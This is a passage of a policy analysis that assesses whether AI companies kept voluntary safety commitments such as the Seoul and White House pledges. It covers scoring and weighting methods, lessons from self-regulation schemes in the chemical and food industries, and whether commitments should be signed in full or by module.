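The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit contain a promise that is easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

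At least half of the 16 original signatories appear to have met the deadline. In an entry dated 8 February 2025, just before the summit, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies with published policies. Others may also have been on time, since METR does not say the entry is complete. A later METR list, which seems to follow the order of publication, puts Magic, Naver and Cohere ahead of some of these eight.

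xAI is a doubtful case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it released a draft and that the final version came out in August 2025. Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts, which is the kind of question an assessor should settle in advance.

MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed, with the summit due the following week. It would be harsh to mark a company down for missing a deadline that fell a few days after it signed.

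By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the 12 were original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. Six companies had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. IBM would fail a yes-or-no indicator because it promised a framework for severe risks. Samsung's result would depend on whether its framework deals with such risks. A short note beside each score would be more informative than awarding half a point.

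By the summer of 2026, at least two of the six still had no framework. The Future of Life Institute found none from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The other four were not among the nine companies it assessed. More than a year had passed since the original deadline, so signing late was no longer much of an excuse.

### What the published frameworks contain

Publishing a document is only part of the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of the 12 frameworks. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and 11 cover model weight security. Only seven describe how the company will make sure its tests bring out a model's full capabilities.

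Three of the nine elements correspond closely to what the companies promised in Seoul. Nine frameworks have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Different companies omit different elements. For example, Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development, while Magic has none for halting release.

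By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, but only six had published one with all three of the main elements they had promised. These six were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An assessor who only counted documents would miss this gap.

Even the six could differ greatly in what they commit to, because METR recorded only whether an element was present. A company gets the same tick for a vague rule about when it will stop development as for a precise one.

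Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure that difference. They scored the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within each area and gave the four areas equal weight.

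The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. All six companies with the main Seoul elements scored 18% or more.

The frameworks lost many of their marks on who can stop a risky decision. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No framework reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

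The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they accept that AI risk management is young compared with the industries they drew on. To see what was already achievable, they combined the best score any company had reached on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54%, three times the median. No company has that score, and a framework assembled from the best parts of 12 others might be awkward to run. But each part exists in at least one company's framework, so the other companies would find it difficult to argue that nobody could write such a commitment.

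All these percentages describe written commitments and do not measure whether companies act on them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results. A company with careful internal practices but a thin public framework would also receive too low a score.

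Assessments often differ because assessors choose to measure different things. Stelling and colleagues score Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, but it looks at conduct as well as documents, so both results can be correct.

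Written commitments also go out of date quickly. The SaferAI score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of its framework. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached 3.4. Some companies had weakened their frameworks by the time SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the older scores are a poor guide to what any company now promises.

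### How averages, minimums and weights change a ranking

Suppose two companies have signed a framework with five modules, one of which is weight security. Company A scores 100 on the other four modules and 0 on weight security. Company B scores 70 on all five. Which has done better depends on how the assessor combines the scores:

| Method | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five modules | 80 | 70 | A |
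| Lowest score on any module | 0 | 70 | B |
| Average with weight security counting for 40% | 60 | 70 | B |

In the last row, the other four modules share the remaining 60% equally. When those four are weighted equally, A's score is 100 minus the percentage assigned to weight security, and B's is always 70. A therefore scores higher when weight security counts for less than 30%, the two companies tie at 30%, and B scores higher above that.

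An average is suitable when good work on one module can make up for poor work on another. A company that does little to educate the public about AI but funds a lot of safety research might reasonably be rated average. The lowest score is a better guide when poor work on one module undermines the value of work on others, as with security. Somebody who steals a model can use it without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its own customers, so A's perfect scores on those safeguards would lose much of their value.

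Minimums have a weakness too, because they can hide large differences between companies' records. If companies were ranked by their lowest score on any of the eight White House commitments, OpenAI would come first with 67%, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would tie for second with 33%. The other 12 companies would tie for last with zero, including Anthropic, which has the second-highest average. Anthropic's only zero was on helping with society's greatest challenges, a commitment that covers areas such as cancer research and education. Apple scored zero on five commitments, so a method that ranks the two companies equally discards too much information. It makes more sense to apply a minimum only to modules whose failure would undermine the others.

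Assessors sometimes set weights without intending to. The researchers who scored the White House commitments weighted all 30 indicators equally. Because public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, public reporting counted three and a half times as much toward a company's total. Nothing in the commitments suggests it is that much more important. If each commitment is weighted equally instead, the average company's score falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

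The top of SaferAI's ranking is just as sensitive to weighting. Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point, mainly because it scores much higher on governance. If risk analysis counted twice as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by less than a point. The scores suggest that the two frameworks are about equally strong by SaferAI's standard, but they don't show that Anthropic's is better.

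An assessor should choose the weights before scoring and publish every module's score next to any overall score. It also helps to recalculate the ranking with a few other reasonable weights. If two companies keep changing places, the overall scores do not show which one did better.

### What a low score can mean

A zero in a table of public evidence usually means that the assessors found no evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without announcing it. Companies can have good reasons not to disclose security work, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute decided that it could not assess investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

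The difference can be large. Suppose Company A's zero on weight security means only that it has published nothing. Its true average could be anywhere from 80 to 100, and its lowest score anywhere from 0 to 100. Company A would still have the higher average, but nobody could tell which company has the higher minimum. Researchers scoring the White House commitments found no relevant evidence for Adobe on any of the three weight security indicators. Adobe's overall score was 37%, but it would be 47% if the company were doing all three things privately. Publishing the range of 37% to 47% would be more accurate than publishing 37% alone.

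The need for secrecy only partly excuses a failure to disclose, though. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described the system it uses to control access to its weights. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. A company could also show the details to an independent auditor or a regulator and publish only the conclusion.

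A company's silence about a commitment is stronger evidence of inaction if the company had a reason to publicize its work. Companies that offer bounties for finding flaws normally want people to know about them, since a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on third-party reporting, and most of them probably had no suitable programme. The ten zero scores on model weight security are much weaker evidence of inaction, because companies have less reason to publicize their security measures.

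Vague promises make scores less reliable, whether a company earns a point or misses it. One White House commitment includes "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", with no indication of how much a company has to do. Meta earned the point for children by working with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because the researchers credited any constructive step, whatever else the company did. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams. Adobe had an AI ethics engineering team but missed the point because the researchers saw no clear evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety staff. Other assessors could reasonably have decided either case differently.

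A low score on a loosely defined promise is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because it may only reflect a difference in how the company and the assessors read the promise. For instance, no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, but that task is so loosely defined that the assessors may have applied a stricter standard than the companies thought they had agreed to.

Some of the White House results fit the pattern of cherry-picking. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of red-teaming across all the risks on the White House's list, which is expensive and could turn up embarrassing results. The list was fairly specific, so vagueness explains less of this gap. Applicability explains some of it, because several of the companies were not building the most advanced models.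 Suspicion of cherry-picking is strongest for large developers such as Google and Meta, which earned points for both internal and external red-teaming but not for covering the whole list. Even for them, the scores don't show whether they avoided a test or ran it without publishing it.

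## Testing whether signing changed what companies do

A company that was already doing what it promised before it signed can score high for keeping its promises even if signing changed nothing. To measure additionality, the change that signing caused, an evaluator has to estimate what the company would have done if it had not signed.

Nobody can directly observe whether signing changed what a company does, and the simplest substitutes are misleading. One is to compare the company's practice before and after it signed, but companies also change for other reasons, such as new technology or a new law. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) report that the US chemical industry cut its toxic emissions, weighted by harmfulness, by nearly half during the period they studied. A voluntary programme began early in that period, and anyone comparing emissions before and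 after it began would have credited it with progress that companies outside the programme also made.

The other simple method is to compare signers with non-signers after the framework has been running for a while, but selection effects can bias this comparison in either direction. Careful companies may be more likely to sign, which makes the framework look more effective than it is. But a company with a poor record may also sign to improve its reputation, and signers can then look worse than non-signers even if the framework is helping them.

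### Comparing how much each group changed

A better method is to measure both groups before and after signing and compare how much each one changed. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In this invented example, an assessor scores two groups of companies out of 100, once before a framework exists and again two years later:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 60 | 70 | +10 |
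| Non-signers | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Gap | 20 | 22 | +2 |

Signers were 20 points ahead of non-signers before anyone signed and 22 points ahead at the end. Signers gained 10 points and non-signers gained 8, so the estimated effect of signing is 2 points.

This calculation assumes that the signers would also have gained 8 points without signing. If they were already improving faster than the others and would have gained 10 points anyway, the true effect is zero. Scores from several earlier years can show whether the two groups had been improving at the same pace. The starting scores matter too, because a company that scores 40 may have easy improvements available that a company at 60 has already made.

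The method also assumes that the framework does not affect companies outside it. Suppose half of the non-signers' 8-point gain came from copying some of the framework's practices. Without the framework, both groups would have gained 4 points. The framework would therefore have raised the signers' score by 6 points and the non-signers' by 4, but the calculation would still give an effect of 2 points.

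Timing can distort the estimate as well. If companies start changing their practices while they negotiate a framework, their baseline will be higher and the framework will look less effective. It will also look less effective if a law that applies mainly to non-signers takes effect at the same time. Chance matters a great deal when the groups are small. In a group of eight companies, one company that gains 16 points for unrelated reasons raises the group's average by 2 points, which is the whole effect in the example.

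### England's Responsibility Deal

Evaluators of England's Public Health Responsibility Deal could not use this method. The Department of Health launched the Deal in March 2011 to get companies and other organisations to act on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work without legislation. Organisations became partners by signing at least one pledge, and most pledges came with a list of possible actions, so partners could choose both which pledges to sign and how to carry them out.

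A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal with funding from the department. In a 2018 overview, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues explain that they had no suitable comparison group or baseline from before the Deal. Instead, the team read partners' plans for meeting their pledges and judged whether the Deal could have brought about each action. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues used this method for food in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015), and for alcohol in a companion paper with the same main title as the overview.

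| | Food | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Actions listed in partners' plans | 312 | 432 |
| Likely due to the Deal | 26% | 11% |
| Possibly due to the Deal | 37% | 24% |
| Already done or under way | 37% | 65% |

The share of actions likely due to the Deal was also low for physical activity (15%) and health at work (7%).

Two researchers rated each plan separately and then tried to agree on a rating, bringing in a third if they could not. They rated an action as likely due to the Deal if the plan presented it as new, such as a promise to put 10% more vegetables in a company's dishes by a certain date. They rated an action as possibly due to the Deal if, for example, the company planned to extend work it had already begun. The Deal's share of the actions was between 26% and 63% for food and between 11% and 35% for alcohol, depending on how many of these uncertain cases it caused. The overview's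 statement that a "large majority" of actions in all four areas appeared to be under way already is therefore too strong for food.

The researchers took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was. A company could have decided to add those vegetables before it had heard of the Deal. The team tested its ratings by rereading 27 of the alcohol plans in which it had found no sign of the Deal's influence. In 26 cases, the company's later progress report was consistent with the plan. This check was useful, but the reports came from the same companies as the plans, and the team did not repeat the check on plans it had credited to the Deal.

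The findings on salt and alcohol labelling make the overall result more believable. Nearly half the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, and the researchers attributed none of those plans to the Deal. The Food Standards Agency, a government regulator, had been working with companies to reduce salt since the early 2000s. The alcohol industry had agreed in 2007 to put health information on its labels, and had mostly done so before the Deal offered a labelling pledge.

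The Deal appears to have had more influence on a pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol in drinks. The researchers rated 36% of the commitments under this pledge as likely due to the Deal and 43% as possibly due to it. But of the 18 companies that reported progress in 2014, ten were developing new lower-alcohol products and only five were removing alcohol from existing ones. If customers bought the new drinks in addition to their usual ones, the companies would have changed what they did without reducing how much alcohol people drank.

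### What partners said, and the industry's reply

Interviews with partners suggest the same thing. For *An evaluation of the Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Durand, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) interviewed 50 people, most of them from partner organisations. Organisations commonly chose a pledge because they were "doing it already" or because they were "playing it safe" by promising only what they were sure they could deliver. One business called two of its pledges "no-brainers" because it was already doing what they required.

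These admissions are fairly good evidence, since partners had little reason to play down their own achievements. The interviews also revealed effects that are easy to miss in the plans. Some partners had done work sooner than they otherwise would have, and others had taken up issues they had not considered before. One organisation said it had started publishing staff absence figures as a direct result of the Deal. The Deal can therefore have contributed to an action that was already under way, if it led the company to finish sooner.

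The alcohol industry rejected the findings. Henry Ashworth, who chaired the Deal's alcohol network and ran the Portman Group, an industry body, accused the researchers of having a "political agenda", The Grocer reported. He said they had ignored major achievements, such as putting health information on 80% of products and removing a billion units of alcohol from the market two years ahead of schedule (a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol). The Department of Health welcomed the research but called it a very small part of a large evaluation.

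*Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group* (2015) states that the researchers had examined data the partners themselves provided, and that organisations had generally signed up to things they were already doing. It adds that the researchers' findings supported a separate analysis that criticised the official evaluation of the billion-unit pledge.

Ashworth's figures measure what the industry achieved, but the researchers were asking why, so the figures do not settle the matter. The 80% figure for labels could be accurate even if the labelling was due more to the 2007 agreement than to the Deal. The billion units are a better argument for the Deal, since the researchers found that it influenced that pledge the most. But the industry would still have to estimate how much alcohol companies would have removed anyway, for example because customers wanted weaker drinks.

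### Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

Researchers had much better data on Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. Chemical plants had been reporting their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so researchers had a baseline. They could also compare members with non-members, because many chemical companies did not belong to the association.

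Every member of the association had to adopt all of Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, whereas the usual worry about selection is that cleaner companies join. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to be members.

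They then compared the pace of improvement before and after the programme began. After they adjusted for differences such as company size, non-members' annual rate of improvement had risen by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The estimated effect of membership, calculated as in the worked example, is a loss of about 9 points a year.

King and Lenox's study found no sign that joining Responsible Care made companies cut pollution faster, but members' slower progress does not prove that joining made them worse. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led the public and campaigners to put more pressure on companies that stayed out. If so, the non-members do not show how members would have done without it. The members' slower progress was also no longer statistically significant in another analysis, which covered only the years from 1990 and allowed for lasting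 differences between companies.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently, by looking for factors that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. Its Louisiana plant would then also come under the programme, even though local conditions there had not changed. If emissions in Louisiana changed afterwards, the programme would be a more likely cause. The method would mislead if Dow developed cleaner technology in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

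Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participating in the programme raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. This is a large difference, since plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average. But the exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper with a smaller sample, found no clear average effect in most analyses and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in several. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

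In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists reached a more favourable result, finding that participation made serious accidents less likely. A single programme can therefore succeed on one aim and fail on another, so an evaluator who measures only one outcome may miss a benefit or a failure.

### Studies that found improvement elsewhere

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan for improving them, assign responsibility for the work and pass an outside audit. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and concluded that certification reduced the time they spent in breach of government regulations. They accounted for each facility's past compliance and for the possibility that better-run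 facilities were more likely to get certified. In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, they found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

These are two of the more encouraging results for voluntary schemes, though later research on ISO 14001 has been mixed. This may be partly because certified facilities do not all follow the standard equally well. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that had put the standard into daily use had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. An average across all certified facilities combines the two groups, so it can understate the standard's effect on companies that follow it and overstate how much a certificate reveals about any one company.

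Companies may also improve mainly where improving is cheap. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, used data on nearly 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010 to study the UN Global Compact, whose members pledge to follow broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental ones. This is close to the definition of cherry-picking, except that it happened after the companies had signed the whole text.

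When a company joins can matter too. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which US electric utilities agreed with the government to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Utilities that joined early cut their emissions more than non-participants, while late joiners tended to take part only symbolically. The early joiners had also faced more political pressure in their home states, which may partly explain their larger cuts. A study that treated all participants alike could have missed the difference between early and late joiners.

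### Why the results differ

The strength of the scheme probably explains some of the variation. An ISO 14001 certificate can cost a facility from $25,000 to more than $100,000, and an auditor checks the result, so companies that want only a better reputation have some reason to stay away. In the years these studies covered, Responsible Care had no outside checks and the Global Compact had no real monitoring, so a company could join either cheaply and do little. Potoski and Prakash offer a similar explanation for ISO 14001's success but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it.

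Strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Responsible Care had different results for pollution and accidents under the same rules. Companies may have had stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A framework that helps companies do what they already want to do may work without much enforcement.

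The studies also used different methods. The Responsibility Deal researchers judged actions one by one from written plans, while the Responsible Care studies measured physical emissions. A company could carry out a new action that the Deal had prompted without affecting anyone's health. The two methods would then give different answers about whether the scheme had worked, and both answers could be right.

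This evidence is a reason to be sceptical of claims that signing an AI framework changes what companies do, but it does not justify assuming that signing has no effect, since it made a difference in some of these schemes. The evidence of an effect is weakest for schemes in which companies report on themselves, as they do under most AI commitments so far.

### Did the White House commitments change anything?

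The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed that September. The researchers scored each company only once, so this gap does not establish that signing early made companies more diligent. It is like having the 70 and the 48 in the worked example without the 60 and the 40.

The early group had only about two more months to act, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more plausible explanation is that the groups contained different types of company. The July group consisted of leading model developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the September group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, for which safety testing of advanced models was less central. At least some of the practices also predated the commitments. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023,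 four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

Early signers may still have made more effort, as they did in Climate Challenge. An evaluator could investigate this by rescoring the same companies on the same indicators, using only documents published before July 2023. The scores would be incomplete, because companies published less about safety then, but they would at least show which points the companies had already earned.

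A comparison group would be harder to find, since most of the leading US developers signed. The July signers could be compared with the September signers, but only over the two months before the second group joined, and few companies could have changed much in that time.

### Anthropic's account of its own policy

Anthropic has made an unusually specific claim that its voluntary policy changed what companies do. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework that requires it to introduce stricter safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability. In a post announcing version 3.0, which changed some of the policy's commitments, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the earlier versions had led it to develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks.

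The first claim has some support. The policy required a set of protections called ASL-3, aimed mainly at people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet that standard. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, after the requirement was written, and it can explain how the requirement led to them. In its review, Anthropic also admits failures that a company interested only in publicity might have left out, including that the capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

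But Anthropic had other reasons to build those classifiers. It has described itself as a safety-focused company since it was founded, and a weapons attack planned with its model would have badly damaged its business. The post omits information an outsider would need to separate these motives from the policy's effect, such as Anthropic's safety plans before September 2023, its spending on the classifiers, or an example of a release it delayed because the safeguards were not ready.

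Anthropic also notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, and presents this as a sign of its policy's influence. But developers with models this capable might have introduced such classifiers without any policy, in which case Anthropic might have done so too. Knowing when and why each company began the work would help show which explanation is right.

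The claim that Anthropic influenced other companies' frameworks depends mostly on timing. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its announcement. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both after Anthropic's announcement, and the resemblance makes some influence likely. But governments were also pressing companies for safety policies, and Google DeepMind's framework came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish this kind of document. The two companies may have modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's but published them because of government pressure.

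Interviews with the people who wrote the other frameworks would be better evidence than the dates. So would early drafts, especially if they referred to Anthropic's policy or showed that work had begun before September 2023. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the policy had some influence, but not that it caused everything that followed.

If the policy did influence other companies, it would also be harder to evaluate. An evaluator who compared Anthropic with OpenAI would be using a comparison group that the policy had already changed. The comparison would understate what the policy achieved, as in the worked example with copying.

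### The records an evaluator needs

Most of these problems are much easier to solve before a company signs than afterwards. Four kinds of record would help:

- **Practice before signing.** This should cover what the company does privately as well as what it publishes. Otherwise a company that responds to a framework by writing up its existing work will appear to have improved. Records from several earlier dates are better than one, because they show whether the company was already improving.
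- **Dated decisions.** Minutes and internal plans can show when a company approved a safeguard, which alternatives it considered and whether anyone mentioned the commitment. The most useful cases are those in which keeping the promise was costly, such as a delayed release or a lost customer.
- **Budgets.** An evaluator needs to know how much money, staff time and computing power went into the promised work each year. Figures for the rest of the safety budget matter as well, since a company could pay for a new commitment by cutting other safety work.
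- **A comparison group.** The evaluator should choose similar companies that have not signed, and collect the same records from them on the same dates. It helps to choose them before seeing any results, and to note which other laws and frameworks apply to each company.

The White House Accord is a good opportunity to collect such records, because its first deadlines are not until 31 December 2026. An evaluator could ask the six signatories now what internal controls, safety teams and outside audits they had before they signed in September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and they are probably the closest comparison for Google, since all three develop AI models and run large cloud businesses. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU Code and may be improving their controls for that reason, but Google has signed it too, so the Code might affect all three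 similarly. Averages across so few companies would not mean much, and the evaluator would learn more by tracing when and why each company hired its auditor.

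## Deciding whether companies may sign in part

Before any company signs a voluntary framework, its organiser has to decide whether companies may sign only some parts or must accept the whole. The EU Code allows partial signing, while the White House Accord does not. Companies can cherry-pick openly if partial signing is allowed. Requiring them to accept everything prevents this at the moment of signing, but some companies may stay away, and those that sign may still neglect the expensive parts.

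### Arguments for a menu

The most obvious argument for allowing companies to sign in part is that more will join. A company that objects to one module can still sign the others, as xAI did with the EU Code. Countries do something similar when they join a treaty with reservations, which state that they do not accept particular provisions. *Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty RUDs*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that reservations and similar conditions have let the United States ratify treaties without taking on obligations that might conflict with its domestic ones.

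A partial signature can also be a first step toward a full one. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Zvobgo, 2024) examined reservations to nine human rights treaties and found that countries withdrew them under pressure from other countries and from the bodies that review compliance. A reservation gives those reviewers a specific gap to ask about. The organiser of an AI framework could likewise ask each company every year about the modules it has not signed. Without such follow-up, there is less reason to expect companies to sign more modules later.

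Menus also suit companies with different businesses. *Plurilateral agreements, multilateralism and economic development* (Hoekman and Mavroidis, 2025) argues that trade agreements among only some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may be better suited to countries that differ in their desire and ability to regulate. In AI, a company that makes only a small image generator may have no use for a module on biological weapons. But a company can skip a module it is unwilling to follow as easily as one it is unable to follow, and a list of signatures does not show which reason applied.

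Finally, a menu encourages companies to be honest. If a company does not intend to carry out a module, it is better for the public to know that at the start than to learn it from an audit two years later. Neumayer (2005), in *Qualified Ratification*, describes a similar dispute about treaties. Some see reservations as a legitimate way for countries that take human rights seriously to allow for their differences, while others think they damage the whole system.

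*Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) recorded reservations to ten human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph and found that countries were more likely to enter them on more demanding provisions. This is good evidence that parties cherry-pick when the rules let them. It also fits the argument about honesty, because the countries said openly which obligations they would not accept.

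### Arguments for a package

Offering commitments only as a package discourages companies from skipping the hard ones. If weight security is a separate module, a company that finds it expensive can drop it and lose only the credit for that module. With a package, the company would also lose the credit for all the other commitments.

A package is also easier for outsiders to understand. A company can sign a three-module menu in seven ways and a five-module menu in 31, but a package in only one. Customers and journalists do not have to look up which parts a company accepted before deciding how much credit it deserves.

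Companies can also use a package to trade concessions. Suppose one developer already protects its model weights well and another already pays for its training data. If matching the other's practice costs each company 6 and is worth 8 to its rival, both gain 2 when both do it. If they could choose modules from a menu, each would do better to sign only the module it already meets and hope that its rival signs both. A package prevents this, but it should take effect only once both have signed. Otherwise either company could stay out and still benefit from the other's signature.

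World trade talks have relied on this kind of exchange. Hoekman and Mavroidis, in *Clubs and the WTO post-Nairobi*, describe the "single undertaking", under which countries must agree on a package that links different issues. According to a commentary from the LSE, the Uruguay Round was the first set of talks to use it. That round ended in 1994 and led to the creation of the WTO. The next round, Doha, began in 2001 and in effect failed in 2015, according to the Cato Institute (2023).

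The LSE commentary links the difficulty of the Doha talks to the combination of a comprehensive package and a tradition of consensus. *WTO 'à la carte' or WTO 'menu du jour'* favours making it easier for groups of members to agree on single issues, and considers the risks to the wider trading system manageable.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company that refuses a finished AI package does not stop others from signing it. The Doha problem is more likely to arise during drafting, if the organiser insists that every company approve the text.

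### A model of two kinds of company

A simple model shows how the choice depends on the companies and on the credit they receive. Credit means everything a company gains by signing, such as a better reputation, new customers or easier dealings with a regulator. A company signs when the credit at least equals the cost, and it carries out whatever it signs. The framework has three modules:

| Module | Safety value | Cost to company A | Cost to company B |
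|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight security | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 8 | 16 |

The companies differ only in the cost of weight security. B might, for instance, have to rebuild computer systems that A designed securely from the start. The table below compares four ways of giving credit:

| Design | A signs | B signs | Value from A | Value from B |
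|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package earning 9 credits | Everything | Nothing | 15 | 0 |
| Menu earning 3 credits per module | Documentation and evaluations | Documentation and evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Menu earning 1, 3 and 5 credits | Everything | Documentation and evaluations | 15 | 5 |
| Menu earning 9 credits for any signature | Documentation | Documentation | 1 | 1 |

Company A accepts the package and does everything in it, because the 9 credits exceed its total cost of 8. Company B would need 16 credits, so it declines. On the menu that pays 3 credits per module, both companies leave out weight security, because it costs even A more than 3 credits.

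The package is better than the menu only if more than a third of the companies resemble A. The package produces 15 for each A-type company and nothing for the rest, while the menu produces 5 for every company. With ten companies, the menu produces 50, while the package produces 45 if three are A-type and 60 if four are.

A menu that awards 1, 3 and 5 credits does better than either. The total is still 9, but the menu gives less for documentation and more for weight security. A does everything, as it would under the package, and B contributes 5 instead of nothing. The organiser needs a fairly good idea of the costs to set these credits, because A would drop weight security if it earned only 3.5.

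The last row shows the worst result, and it may be the closest to how the public treats AI pledges. If observers give a company full credit for being a signatory, neither company has any reason to go beyond the least demanding module. A package avoids this problem because companies must sign all of it or none. The EU Code partly avoids it because its legal benefit covers only the chapters a company signs, though the company's reputation may still benefit as if it had signed them all.

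The model also shows why offering everyone the same terms can be wasteful. Bringing B into the package would require raising the credit to 16, and A would then collect 16 credits for work that costs it 8. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* identifies this waste in treaties that offer every country the same agreement regardless of its costs. Separate deals reduce the waste, but somebody has to negotiate each one. A menu with different credits for different modules is a compromise, because every company sees the same terms and chooses for itself.

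### What the model leaves out

The model adds up the value of each module separately, but some modules work only together. Suppose evaluations are worthless without weight security, because a company that discovers its AI is dangerous cannot stop a thief from taking it. The menu offering 3 credits per module would then produce a value of only 1 from each company, for documentation. The package would still produce 15 from each company like A, so it would produce more in total if more than one company in 15 resembled A.

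Harm can also depend on the least careful company. If attackers could do the same damage with weights stolen from any developer, securing A's weights would achieve little while B's remained exposed. Suppose weight security is worth 10 per company only when every company has it. With one company of each type, the package would produce 5, all from A's documentation and evaluations, and the menu would produce 10. B would not secure its weights under either design, so to change that, the organiser would have to reduce B's costs or a government would have to require the work by law.

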